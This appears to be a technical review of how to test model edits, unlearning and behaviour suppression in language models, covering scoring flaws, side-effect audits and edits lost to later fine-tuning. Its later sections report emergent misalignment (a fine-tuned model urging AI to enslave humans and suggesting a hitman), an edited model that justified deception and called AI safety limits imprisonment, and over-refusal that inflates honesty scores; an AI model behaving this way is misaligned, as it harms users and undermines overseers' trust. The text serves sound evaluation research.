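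The language test used 100 items translated from English into Spanish, French, Chinese, Thai, Malay, Vietnamese, Bengali and Hindi. Editing and testing in the same language worked consistently only for Qwen2-7B with DINM. DINM did much worse on the other models, particularly in Bengali and Hindi. Edits made in English mostly failed to protect those models in other languages.

The counts for Qwen2-7B, out of 100 answers, show that the results also depend on the method:

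| Language of the edit | Language of the test | Unsafe after DINM | Unsafe after FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | English | 84 | 84 |
| No edit | Chinese | 86 | 86 |
| English | English | 7 | 31 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 5 | 82 |
| English | Chinese | 3 | 41 |

With FT-M, editing in English made the model safer in Chinese than editing in Chinese did. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that FT-M's effects barely transfer between languages. A developer can't predict such results from the English score, so they have to test each language.

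### When the test gives away the answer

Tests of factual edits have a different weakness, in that they can overstate how well the edits work. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering collections. They used six editing methods to correct Llama-2-7B-Chat's wrong answers, one at a time, and then asked the questions again under ordinary test conditions. The edited models answered 38.5% correctly on average, whereas earlier studies had reported about 96%.

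Much of the gap comes from how those studies generated and scored the answers. In normal use, a model builds on the tokens it has written, so an early mistake affects everything after it. In teacher forcing, the tester places the correct answer after the question and checks whether the model would have predicted each token of that answer. After a mistake, the model continues from the correct token instead of its own.

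One QAEdit question asks who was married to the photographer Grete Stern, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. Suppose the name consists of the tokens "Hor", "acio", "Copp" and "ola", and the model would answer "Walter" on its own. Teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier tokens, so the model can miss "Hor" and "Copp" but still guess "acio" after "Hor" and "ola" after "Copp", scoring 50% without knowing whom Stern married.

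Teacher forcing inflates scores even before an edit. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 45.7% with teacher forcing on the answers that the edits were supposed to teach it, but only 18.1% when it wrote its own answers. The problem could be worse with refusals, because many models would predict "can't help with that" after "I'm sorry, but I". A teacher-forced test would therefore be a poor measure of whether the model would begin a refusal on its own.

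The older tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything the model writes afterwards. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each difference on Llama-3-8B, using 3,000 of their questions. The table shows reliability as the test becomes more realistic. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
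| Usual editing test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Instructions added to the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Model writes its own answer | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| A language model judges the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Answer runs to its natural end | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

For every method except GRACE, letting the answer run on lowered scores more than removing teacher forcing did. Some models repeated the right name over and over. Others added something false, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" in reply to a question about April Fools' Day. Some of these edits had made the model give the right answer but not stop after it, which is a smaller fault than failing to give the answer.

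Cutting off the output is especially risky in a test of suppression. A model might write "I can't help with that" and then give the harmful instructions anyway, and a tester who stopped reading after the first sentence would record a refusal. Something similar happens with facts. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* describes an edited model that gave the new answer at first, then retracted it and went back to the old one. (The 2026 paper gives that reply a score of zero.)

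These results were for single edits. After 1,000 edits in a row, FT-M's average reliability in the realistic test was 40.5%, and the average for the other methods was about 3%.

Newer methods do better. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) propose a fine-tuning method that avoids the weight changes most likely to harm the model's other abilities. They made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran the stricter kind of test on the edited model, with and without question-answering instructions in the prompt.

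| Method | Correct with instructions | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% |
| CrispEdit, edits in successive batches | 71.1% | 72.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% |
| Fine-tuning one selected layer | 69.5% | 25.2% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The figures come from the team that developed CrispEdit, but they suggest that editing can still work under realistic tests. They also qualify an earlier result from *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, where the paper's method, fine-tuning one selected layer, scored 99.0% on Llama-3-8B after the same number of edits, though not necessarily on the same questions.

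### Choosing the old answer after writing the new one

An edited model may generate the new answer to a question but still select the old one when both are offered as options. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance. They edited 1,000 facts with three methods, then gave the model multiple-choice questions whose options included its original answer and the new one.

| Method | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer |
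|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

RLEdit and UltraEdit taught the model to write the new answers but barely changed its multiple-choice answers. Gu and colleagues conclude that these edits didn't really change what the model had stored. A more cautious reading is that the edits failed to carry over to a different question format, though that would also be a serious limitation. Steering a model towards bad medical advice had the opposite effect, changing its multiple-choice answers much more than its writing, so neither format can replace the other.

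Text earlier in the conversation can also undo an edit. When the prompt included a passage supporting the original answer, the AlphaEdit model chose the new answer only 5.9% of the time. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a model should often rely on a document the user supplies. Irrelevant passages lowered RLEdit's score from 41.9% to 21.9%, which is harder to justify, although the unedited model's score also fell by about half. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) also found that earlier text can distract a model from an edited fact, especially if it contains words closely related to the original answer. Most tests present each question without earlier text, so they would miss this effect.

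### Negation

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues tried every combination of "is" and "is not" in the edit and the test prompt. These are the shares of prompts to which Llama-3-8B gave the edited answer, such as "English" for Danielle Darrieux's mother language, after 2,000 edits with MEMIT:

| Edit | Test | CounterFact | ZsRE | Wiki-Counterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | "is" | 98.2% | 95.5% | 77.5% |
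| "is" | "is not" | 69.4% | 87.0% | 6.2% |
| "is not" | "is not" | 97.8% | 94.8% | 73.7% |
| "is not" | "is" | 81.5% | 83.5% | 43.6% |

A model that understood the edits would score low in the second and fourth rows. All nine methods did badly on CounterFact, scoring 67% to 77% in the second row and 76% to 86% in the fourth. The paper says the methods collapsed on all four datasets, but on Wiki-Counterfact every method scored below 9% in the second row, so negation at test time mostly worked there. The paper doesn't convincingly explain why.

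Liu and colleagues blame the objective that these methods share. It rewards the model for outputting "English" after Darrieux's name but includes no examples where "English" would be wrong. They compare this to an adversarial attack, which finds any small change that produces the desired output, whether or not the change makes sense.

Language models compute each token's activations only from that token and the ones before it, which supports part of this argument. Since "is" or "is not" comes after "Darrieux", the edited layer receives the same key and writes the same value at "Darrieux" in both cases. Any difference has to come from later processing.

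However, the experiment's tables leave out an important comparison with how an unedited model handles negated questions about facts it already knows. Yoon, Lim and colleagues tested this in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) by asking eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the models knew the answer to the original question, they gave the same answer to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 71% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

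The prompts differ, so one can't directly subtract these rates from the edited models' rates. But 69.4% on CounterFact no longer looks like clear evidence of a fault in the editing, because the edited fact may have the same weakness as the model's other knowledge. Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it, so an edit that makes the model nearly certain of the new answer could make the problem worse.

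The fourth row is more damaging, since a model taught that Darrieux's language is *not* English shouldn't then give English as the answer. But all nine methods locate and rewrite particular weights, so without a test of ordinary fine-tuning on the same negated sentences, the result can't show that every kind of editing has this fault.

On CounterFact's true-or-false test, the nine methods scored between 27% and 37% with Qwen2.5-7B and between 46% and 77% with Llama-3-8B. Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model labelled true both before and after the edit. The score therefore mostly measures how often an edit changed the model's label from false to true, and guessing wouldn't be expected to score 50%. Still, many edits changed the model's answer to a question without making it label a statement of the same fact as true.

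These findings suggest that the problem lies more in the objective than in editing itself. Yoon and colleagues reduced negation failures by training models on them, so the weakness is at least partly correctable. A method like MEMIT could include the negated prompt in its search for a new output vector, so that the vector leads to "English" after "is" but not after "is not". Liu's team didn't try this, and such a vector may not exist for every fact.

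Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) found in *The Tokens Remember* that edited or unlearned content can return when the input is divided into different tokens, even if its wording is unchanged. This is a risk mainly for developers who publish their models' weights.

### Models whose training data are fully known

Researchers rarely know everything a large model has learned about a subject, so they can't list all the answers an edit should change. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) avoids this problem by training small models entirely on invented facts. Each fact links a subject to an object through one of six relations, just as "works at" links a person to a company. The models have 31 million parameters and learn facts about up to 170,000 subjects.

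In one experiment, the first relation always determined the second, so that anyone who knew one answer could work out the other. ROME changed the first answer every time, but the second changed in only 90% of cases. Iofinova and Alistarh then trained models to "forget" the first relation by giving the same answer for every subject. Full fine-tuning succeeded but barely changed the second relation, so a user could still recover the "forgotten" information by asking about the second. With LoRA at lower ranks, the forgetting carried over to the second relation more often but was less thorough on the first.

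A third set of facts had the form "Mary works at Acme, Acme is in Springfield, Mary lives in Springfield". Changing Mary's employer almost never changed the models' answers about where she lived. This is weaker evidence against the editing methods, because the models seem to have memorised these facts separately without learning the rule that connects them, and an edit can't spread through a rule the model hasn't learned.

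These experiments used tiny models and an artificial language, so the percentages won't apply to a commercial chatbot. But the results show that a test can miss information that remains in the model, even when two questions are perfectly linked in the training data. A developer testing for package names should therefore ask for recommendations, installation commands and import lines separately. BOUND is a real example of suppression that carries over only partly, since its benefit is smaller in written code.

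### A test protocol

The following checks are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The unedited model should be tested too, because the edit did not cause any weakness that model already had.

1. Free generation. Let the model write complete replies, with the same instructions, settings and length limit that users will have. Take several samples for each prompt, because a behaviour that appears in one reply out of twenty may never show up if the software always picks the most probable token. Even if none of 100 independent replies shows the behaviour, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

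2. Coherence. Count repetitive, empty and irrelevant replies as failures before calculating a success rate. For the coding assistant, include replies that should name a package but don't. If many replies fail, make the edit weaker and start again, since the later scores would mean little.

3. Paraphrase. Reword the prompts and vary the kind of task as well. For harmful requests, include types of attack prompt that the training data didn't contain. Changing the question alone isn't enough, as the SafeEdit results showed.

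4. Negation. For an edited fact, use negated prompts and true-or-false statements. For a behaviour, the equivalent is a prompt where the usually unwanted output is right. A model trained not to flatter should still agree with a user who insists on a correct date, and a coding assistant should still be able to make up a name for a new package.

5. Other languages. Translate the prompts into the languages that users are likely to write in, especially those with little training data, and have a fluent speaker check some of the translations. Run the coherence check again in each language, because an edit that leaves English readable may not do the same for Hindi.

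6. Long conversations. Place the test prompt after several exchanges on another subject, and then after several on a related one. For flattery, have the user object more than once. A model that holds its position after the first objection may give in after the third.

7. Human reading. Have people read a random sample of complete replies, including ones that passed, without knowing which model wrote them. In Dong and colleagues' check, two annotators agreed with the safety classifier on at least 95% of answers. But those answers came from Qwen2-7B, the model that repeated itself least, so the check says little about how the classifier handles broken text. Readers should therefore also see some of the worst-looking output, and should judge whether each reply is any use to the person who asked.

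## Measuring side effects

A model can pass every test of suppression and still have become worse at something nobody tested. Some side effects are closely related to the suppressed behaviour. For example, a coding assistant that stops inventing Python packages may also stop naming real ones. Others are more distant, such as an assistant becoming less honest. Tests can sensibly start with related prompts, then move to random text, general abilities, and finally character and values. The broad tests come later because their average scores can hide serious damage to a few prompts.

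### What locality scores miss

Locality is supposed to compare the edited model's answers with the original model's. In practice, many studies of factual editing compare them with the correct answers in a dataset. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, put 2,000 of the usual test questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found three problems:

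- The model often doesn't know the dataset's answer, so the test can't show whether an edit preserved its knowledge. Only 33% of its answers agreed with the dataset.
- A correct answer can take several forms, such as "MIT" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Even on the questions where the model agreed with the dataset, it matched the exact wording 0.5% of the time.
- Teacher forcing gives credit for guesses, as it does in tests of reliability. On the questions where the model disagreed with the dataset, it still scored 37.6%.

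Another common score checks only whether the old answer is still more probable than the one introduced by the edit, so it misses any change that doesn't reverse their order. Liu and colleagues propose comparing the original and edited models' next-token predictions directly, by KL divergence or by overlap, the share of the original model's k most probable tokens that are still in the top k after the edit.

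To see which scores respond to damage, they made 2,000 edits with MEMIT and varied the constant that protects old knowledge. These are results on a version of CounterFact:

| Protection constant | Matches dataset's answer | Prefers old answer to new | KL divergence | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 21.3% | 89.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 22.2% | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% |
| 15,000 (usual) | 23.4% | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% |
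| 150 | 23.0% | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% |

The two older scores hardly change, even when the model's top token is different on a quarter of the prompts. On the other dataset, ZsRE, the share of unchanged top tokens fell from 82.6% to 29.4% over the same range of constants, while the teacher-forced score stayed slightly above the unedited model's.

The older scores also rank editing methods inconsistently across datasets. Liu and colleagues ranked ten methods on both datasets and measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Average agreement was 0.10 for the older scores and 0.82 for the new ones. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit and MEMIT look equally safe by the older scores, but AlphaEdit's KL divergence is 0.63 and MEMIT's is 0.43.

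The new scores are limited too, because they cover only the first token after the prompt and count a harmless switch from "MIT" to "Massachusetts" as damage. They also favour methods that barely edit anything. WISE kept the same top token on 97.7% of the CounterFact prompts, but its reliability was only 18.0%, so locality scores are of little use without reliability scores.

### Output vector editing: tests at three distances

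Language models sometimes recite training text that may be private or under copyright. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) suppress chosen passages and measure the side effects more thoroughly than usual.

Their method edits the values in MLP layers, which they call output vectors. It picks a token in the passage, finds the neurons that push hardest for it, and changes their values to push against it. Ideally the scores of all other tokens would stay the same. But in OLMo-7B, the main test model, a value has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so this is impossible, and the method calculates the closest fit by least squares:

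change in value = δ(UUᵀ)⁻¹u

Here u is the token's stored vector, U contains the stored vectors of all tokens, and δ is the requested change in the token's score. The edit achieves only a fraction c of that change, and c depends on the token. At the paper's usual strength, the edit multiplies a neuron's push towards the token by 1 − 21c. If c is 0.2, the neuron pushes against the token 3.2 times as hard as it pushed for it before. If c is 0.02, it keeps 58% of its original push. The best version, OVE-MA, therefore looks for tokens where it predicts that a small change in the weights will have a large effect. It makes at most 5 or 20 value changes per passage.

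OLMo-7B's training text is public, so researchers could look for passages that the model recites. They found 6,831 candidates using teacher forcing, but the model reproduced only 634 of them when it generated text freely. After an edit, a passage counts as recoverable if any of 21 outputs, generated in several ways, is close to the original.

The side-effect tests work at three distances:

1. Same-target controls are other texts in which the suppressed token is the correct next word and the original model predicted it. If an edit suppresses "single" in the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, a control might be "She bought a single ticket".
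2. Random contexts are 20 places in other text for each passage, where the team measures the KL divergence between the original and edited models.
3. General tests measure perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on three benchmarks of common sense, science and factual knowledge.

The comparison method, REVS, also edits values but makes an average of 376 changes per passage. In this table, the model starts from its original weights for each passage.

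| Method | Passages still recoverable | Same-target predictions broken | KL on random contexts | Largest benchmark change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVE-MA, 5 changes | 24.5% | 19.3% | 0.0004 | −0.3 points |
| OVE-MA, 20 changes | 2.1% | 53.3% | 0.0023 | −0.6 points |
| REVS | 32.0% | 4.1% | 0.0001 | −0.2 points |

The same-target controls show that the strongest of the three edits broke more than half of the correct predictions of the suppressed tokens, although all three edits look harmless on the benchmarks alone. A developer who suppresses an invented package name could run a similar control by testing real package names that share tokens with it.

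Hakimi and colleagues then suppressed 100 passages one after another without resetting the model, and repeated this in three different orders. The table shows the average rise in perplexity from its value of 16.59 before editing.

| Passages edited | OVE-MA, 5 changes | OVE-MA, 20 changes | REVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.27 | +0.88 | +0.01 |
| 25 | +0.93 | +2.26 | +0.59 |
| 50 | +1.30 | +3.21 | +0.98 |
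| 100 | +52.88 | +255.17 | +2.10 |

OVE-MA still looked fairly safe after 50 passages, but after 100 its average accuracy on the common-sense benchmark had fallen by 15 to 20 points. The damage depended heavily on the order of the edits. With five changes per passage, the final rise in perplexity was 1.51 in one order and 107.65 in another, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a series of edits is safe. The number of changes is a poor guide to their total size. After 100 passages, OVE-MA with five changes per passage had moved the weights about four times as far as REVS had.

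OVE-MA's advantage in suppression did not hold on the three other models tested. On Llama2-7B, REVS left 14.0% of passages recoverable, compared with 57.7% for OVE-MA with five changes and 18.0% with twenty. However, REVS also lowered benchmark scores on that model by 4 to 9 points, while OVE-MA barely affected them. A method's side effects therefore need to be measured again on each new model.

### Why repeated edits can wreck a model

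A similar collapse happens when developers correct facts in successive batches. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in 20 rounds of 100. The edits and the model's general abilities held up for about ten rounds, then deteriorated quickly and had almost completely collapsed by round 20.

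Zhang and colleagues explain this by splitting each MLP matrix into pieces σuvᵀ of different strengths, as Shuttleworth and colleagues did to study LoRA. They report three findings:

- The strongest pieces do most of the work. Matrices rebuilt from only the top pieces, with 5% of the total strength, preserved 62.6% of the model's performance on a set of language tests.
- These pieces are also the most fragile. Random changes did severe damage when they acted on the strongest pieces, and very little when changes of the same size acted on the weakest.
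- Editing gradually rotates the strongest directions. By round 20 they were nearly perpendicular to where they had started.

Their remedy, REVIVE, filters each update before applying it. It expresses the update in the original matrix's own directions,

ΔW = sum over i and j of αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ

and sets αᵢⱼ to zero whenever uᵢ or vⱼ belongs to one of the strongest pieces. Suppose the original matrix is diag(10, 1), so its strongest piece uses only the first coordinate. If an editor proposes the update [[0.4, 1.6], [0.5, 0.3]], REVIVE applies [[0, 0], [0, 0.3]].

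Without this filter, the general abilities of Llama-3-8B fell to nearly zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT or RECT, a method designed for repeated editing. With AlphaEdit, they held up until about 8,000 edits. With the filter, models kept an average of 86% of their original performance after 10,000 edits. On ZsRE, the filter raised MEMIT's reliability after 10,000 edits from 0.08% to 83.45%.

The filter's success is good evidence that damage to the strongest directions contributes to the collapse. But the filter also keeps the updates from growing, so some of the benefit may come from smaller updates. In one GPT-J matrix, the overall size of the weights rose from 106 to 20,947 over 10,000 edits with MEMIT, but only to 163 with REVIVE. The experiment with equal-sized random changes shows that direction matters as well.

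REVIVE protects general abilities better than it protects related facts. After 10,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT and REVIVE, the score on neighbouring subjects was 62%, compared with 90% for the unedited model. A developer who edits repeatedly should rerun the near and broad tests and save the weights after every round. Training on all the corrections together may avoid the problem, as breadth-first fine-tuning did for 100,000 facts.

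### An audit that doesn't start from a list

A benchmark can only detect changes that its designers thought to measure. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, instead have language models read the replies of the original and changed models and look for differences. The audit has five steps:

1. Paired generations. Sort a large set of prompts into groups on similar subjects, and have both models reply to each prompt under the same settings.
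2. Proposed differences. For each group, show GPT-5 about 20 replies from each model and ask it to describe how they differ.
3. Blind validation. Give a second language model the description and a new reply, without revealing which model wrote it. The judge scores from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits the description of the original model.
4. Correction for false discoveries. Accept only the descriptions that predict authorship better than chance, after allowing for the number of descriptions tested.
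5. Summary. Have GPT-5 group the accepted differences into themes.

The usual measure of success in step 3 is AUC, the probability that a random reply from the original model gets a higher score than a random reply from the changed one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Step 4 matters because, with 135 descriptions and a 5% threshold, about seven would pass by luck even if the models were identical. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × rank/135. It accepts the description with that p-value and all those ranked before it. If 41 pass, for example, the 41st has a p-value of at most 0.015. On average, this keeps false discoveries to at most about 5% of the accepted descriptions.

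To check the audit, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed a model to adopt 36 personas, such as a Buddhist or a narcissist. The audit identified the persona in every run, even from prompts about other subjects.

They then audited three changed models. The most changed was a Llama3.1-8B trained on a large collection of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The other two, a Llama3-8B after ten edits with ROME and a Llama2-7B trained to forget Harry Potter, had narrower changes. For these two, the table gives averages over three runs.

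| Prompts | Differences proposed | Accepted after ROME | Accepted after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about personality and values | 135 | 41 | 0 |
| Openings of Wikipedia sentences | 50 | 37 | 10 |
| Questions about common misconceptions | 15 | 13 | 0.7 |

The ROME edits had looked successful, with average reliability rising from 36% to 98% and locality at 80%. When the model had to answer yes or no to the personality statements, the average probability shifted by only about 0.015.

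The written replies had changed much more. The edited model repeatedly mentioned Belarus, Albania and the USSR, and it described entertainers as exiles and political prisoners. The edits themselves probably caused this, since one had replaced the city where the theatre director Abel Seyler lived when he died with Tirana, the Albanian capital, and another had changed a similar answer to Tajikistan. The model also turned open questions into questionnaires. More worryingly, it justified harm or deception more readily and tended to describe safety restrictions on AI as imprisonment.

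These changes vary in size. The description of entertainers recast as political figures had an AUC of 0.88. Two of the differences about deception and escape had AUCs of about 0.58, so the judge did only slightly better than guessing. Someone reading a few replies would probably notice the change involving Albania but miss the change in values.

The audit has several limits:

- It finds only what the prompts bring out. The personality statements revealed nothing about the Harry Potter model, while the sentence openings did.
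- It samples typical replies, cut off at 112 tokens, so it can miss rare failures and anything that appears late in a long answer.
- Passing validation doesn't confirm every part of a description. If a description mentions both Albania and deception, the judge may be relying entirely on Albania. The themes in the final summary get no statistical test of their own.
- The judge affects the count. Averaged over the three sets of prompts, the main judge accepted 29 differences after ROME, while two other judges accepted 14 and 17. All three found larger effects from ROME than from unlearning.

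An audit of this size costs around $20, or about ten cents per proposed difference. That is cheap enough to run on any model before release, and a developer can then write targeted tests for the differences it finds.

### Over-refusal and honesty

Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, is an easy side effect to cause, as Anthropic found when searching for training methods. The basic test compares how often the model refuses harmful requests with how often it refuses harmless ones that look similar. Suppose a fix raises the refusal rate from 60% to 90% on harmful requests and from 5% to 35% on harmless ones. Both rates have risen by 30 points, so the model may have become more reluctant in general without getting better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

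Scoring of other behaviours can hide this problem. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use two rules. When testing for abuse or dangerous instructions, they count a refusal as a good response. When testing for sycophancy, deception or hallucination, they leave refusals out, because a refusal contains no claim to check. A model can improve its score under either rule by refusing more. Under the second rule, for example, a model that gives 30 false answers to 100 questions has an error rate of 30%. If it then refuses 40 of the questions, including 25 that it used to get wrong, the rate falls to 5 out of 60, or about 8%. Domingues and colleagues therefore report the refusal rate alongside the other scores.

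Unlearning can also make a model less truthful. In the audit by Pope and colleagues, the Harry Potter model often produced unfinished sentences, vague answers or falsehoods about subjects unrelated to the books. For example, it described liturgical gloves as Buddhist. The effect was mild, with a highest AUC of 0.64.

A drop in accuracy doesn't show whether unlearning has made a model less honest. Suppose two models both fall from 60 correct answers in 100 to 20. One now answers "I don't know" 40 more times, and the other gives 40 more false answers. Their accuracy is the same, but the second is much worse for users. Counting correct answers, false answers and "I don't know" separately would show the difference, both on the forgotten subject and on others. It would also help to ask the model how confident it is in its answers, since its confidence should fall when it loses knowledge.

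The problem is partly due to the design of the TOFU benchmark, which counts fluent wrong answers as successful forgetting. "I don't know" isn't always accurate either, since the model's activations may still contain the answer. When a developer has deliberately blocked a subject, "I can't discuss that" is a more honest reply.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task sometimes changes a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security hole. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also told users that AI should enslave humans and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman.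 The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

On eight selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the original study found a rate of only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

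Betley and colleagues ran three control experiments, and none produced similar misalignment:

- They trained on secure code.
- They trained on the same insecure code, but with users who asked for it, for example to teach a class.
- They trained a model to comply with harmful requests.

The result with the class suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself. The models trained on insecure code still usually refused openly harmful requests, so a test of refusals could miss the problem.

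The format of the test also affects how much misalignment it finds. Misalignment increased when the questions asked for answers as code. In another experiment, GPT-4o learned to continue number sequences with numbers such as 666 and 911, and it gave misaligned answers most often when the questions resembled the training prompts. A developer should therefore test a model's behaviour in the format of the training data as well as in ordinary conversation.

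Three studies suggest that misbehaviour spreads beyond the training task because training strengthens a bad character the model could already represent. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found that a model can learn to misbehave only on the training task, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. The work on persona subspaces found that four unrelated kinds of harmful training share a small set of directions in the model's activations, which exist before fine-tuning. Projecting these directions out during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to an unmodified model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five highest-ranked attention heads were the same in every misaligned model it tested.

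Some of the evidence is less solid. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the misalignment, but this recovery largely disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for reply length. The effect also varies between questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used the model's activations before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would get worse answers afterwards. This might one day help developers choose their tests.

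Domingues and colleagues designed the EMERGE benchmark to measure the effect more carefully. It has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours: abuse, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. It compares each model with its original version, leaves out items on the subject of the training data, and tracks general ability and coherence so that a broken model doesn't count as a malicious one. Across eight open models and 13 training datasets, models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment had very different rates of the individual behaviours. A single overall score could therefore miss a large rise in deception if another behaviour became less common.

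For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with good replies. These controls showed almost no emergent misalignment, which is reassuring for behaviour suppression because suppression datasets contain much the same kind of data. The greater risk is probably a dataset with bad replies labelled as good, like the toxic comments marked "non-toxic" that spoiled a LoRA comparison described earlier. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so small differences between the models' profiles may be noise. A developer who sees a worrying change can check it by repeating the training with another random seed before trying to explain it.

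## Whether suppression survives later changes to the model

A suppressed behaviour can return when other people change the model after its release, even if the developer tested it thoroughly. This can happen when a company fine-tunes the model on customer conversations, a hobbyist averages its weights with another model's, or an app maker compresses it to fit on a phone. These people may not know that the developer suppressed anything.

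### Fine-tuning after factual edits

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) made up to 10,000 factual edits to GPT2-XL, GPT-J and two Llama models, using MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND. They then fine-tuned the edited models on unrelated questions and tested the edits again. They compared 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and training method, including controls. The table shows success rates for 10,000 edits from ZsRE, before and after fine-tuning on commonsense questions.

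| Model | Editing method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 96.6% | 66.5% | 89.4% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 89.8% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 62.6% | 20.3% | 63.4% |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 62.3% | 25.8% | 22.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 48.6% | 48.6% | 14.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | AlphaEdit | 84.3% | 46.0% | 24.4% |

Averaged over these models and all numbers of edits, full fine-tuning lowered the success rate by about 38%, and LoRA and DoRA by 29% to 30%. The results varied widely by model. Full fine-tuning did much more damage than LoRA on Llama-2, but LoRA did more on GPT-J, so a developer can't protect an edit just by asking users to fine-tune only with LoRA.

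AlphaEdit's edits were usually more fragile than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is a drawback of AlphaEdit's design, which places edits in directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses, so later training can overwrite them without being penalised. They didn't test this explanation.

They also counted the individual edits that worked before fine-tuning and failed afterwards. The highest share was 25.27%, for AlphaEdit on GPT-J with LoRA. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the success rate for the same combination falls from 89.8% to 50.0%, so at least 44% of the successful edits failed. The two measures may treat partly correct answers differently.

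A model that loses an edit doesn't always return to its old answer. One edit made a model answer "Philadelphia" instead of "Paris" when asked where the engraver Laurent Cars worked. After fine-tuning, it answered "London". A test that checks only for the original unwanted output could miss a new wrong answer.

Cheng and colleagues also report that training only the edited layers, or only the other layers, erases more edits than training every layer, but this finding may result from a copying error. For Llama-2 with 100 and 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, their comparison lists success rates of 98.00% and 90.55% after training every layer. The main results table lists the same numbers for GPT2-XL with DoRA, and lists 61.00% and 56.90% for Llama-2. If the main table is correct, training selected layers left 58% to 72% of edits working and erased no more than training every layer.

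Suppressed behaviours may be more exposed than facts. Commonsense questions never mention Laurent Cars's workplace, but a company's customer conversations may well contain flattery.

### Fine-tuning after edits to image generators

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, ran a similar study on Stable Diffusion and FLUX. They used UCE to remove unsafe content and reduce gender stereotypes, and ReFACT, which edits the text encoder, to change how objects and people look. Much of the later fine-tuning taught the models to imitate the manga series Naruto, which had nothing to do with the edits. People then judged Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures for 50 prompts that tend to produce unsafe content:

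| Version | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Blocked by the built-in filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Edited | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Edited, then full fine-tuning | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Edited, then LoRA | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Edited, then DoRA | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

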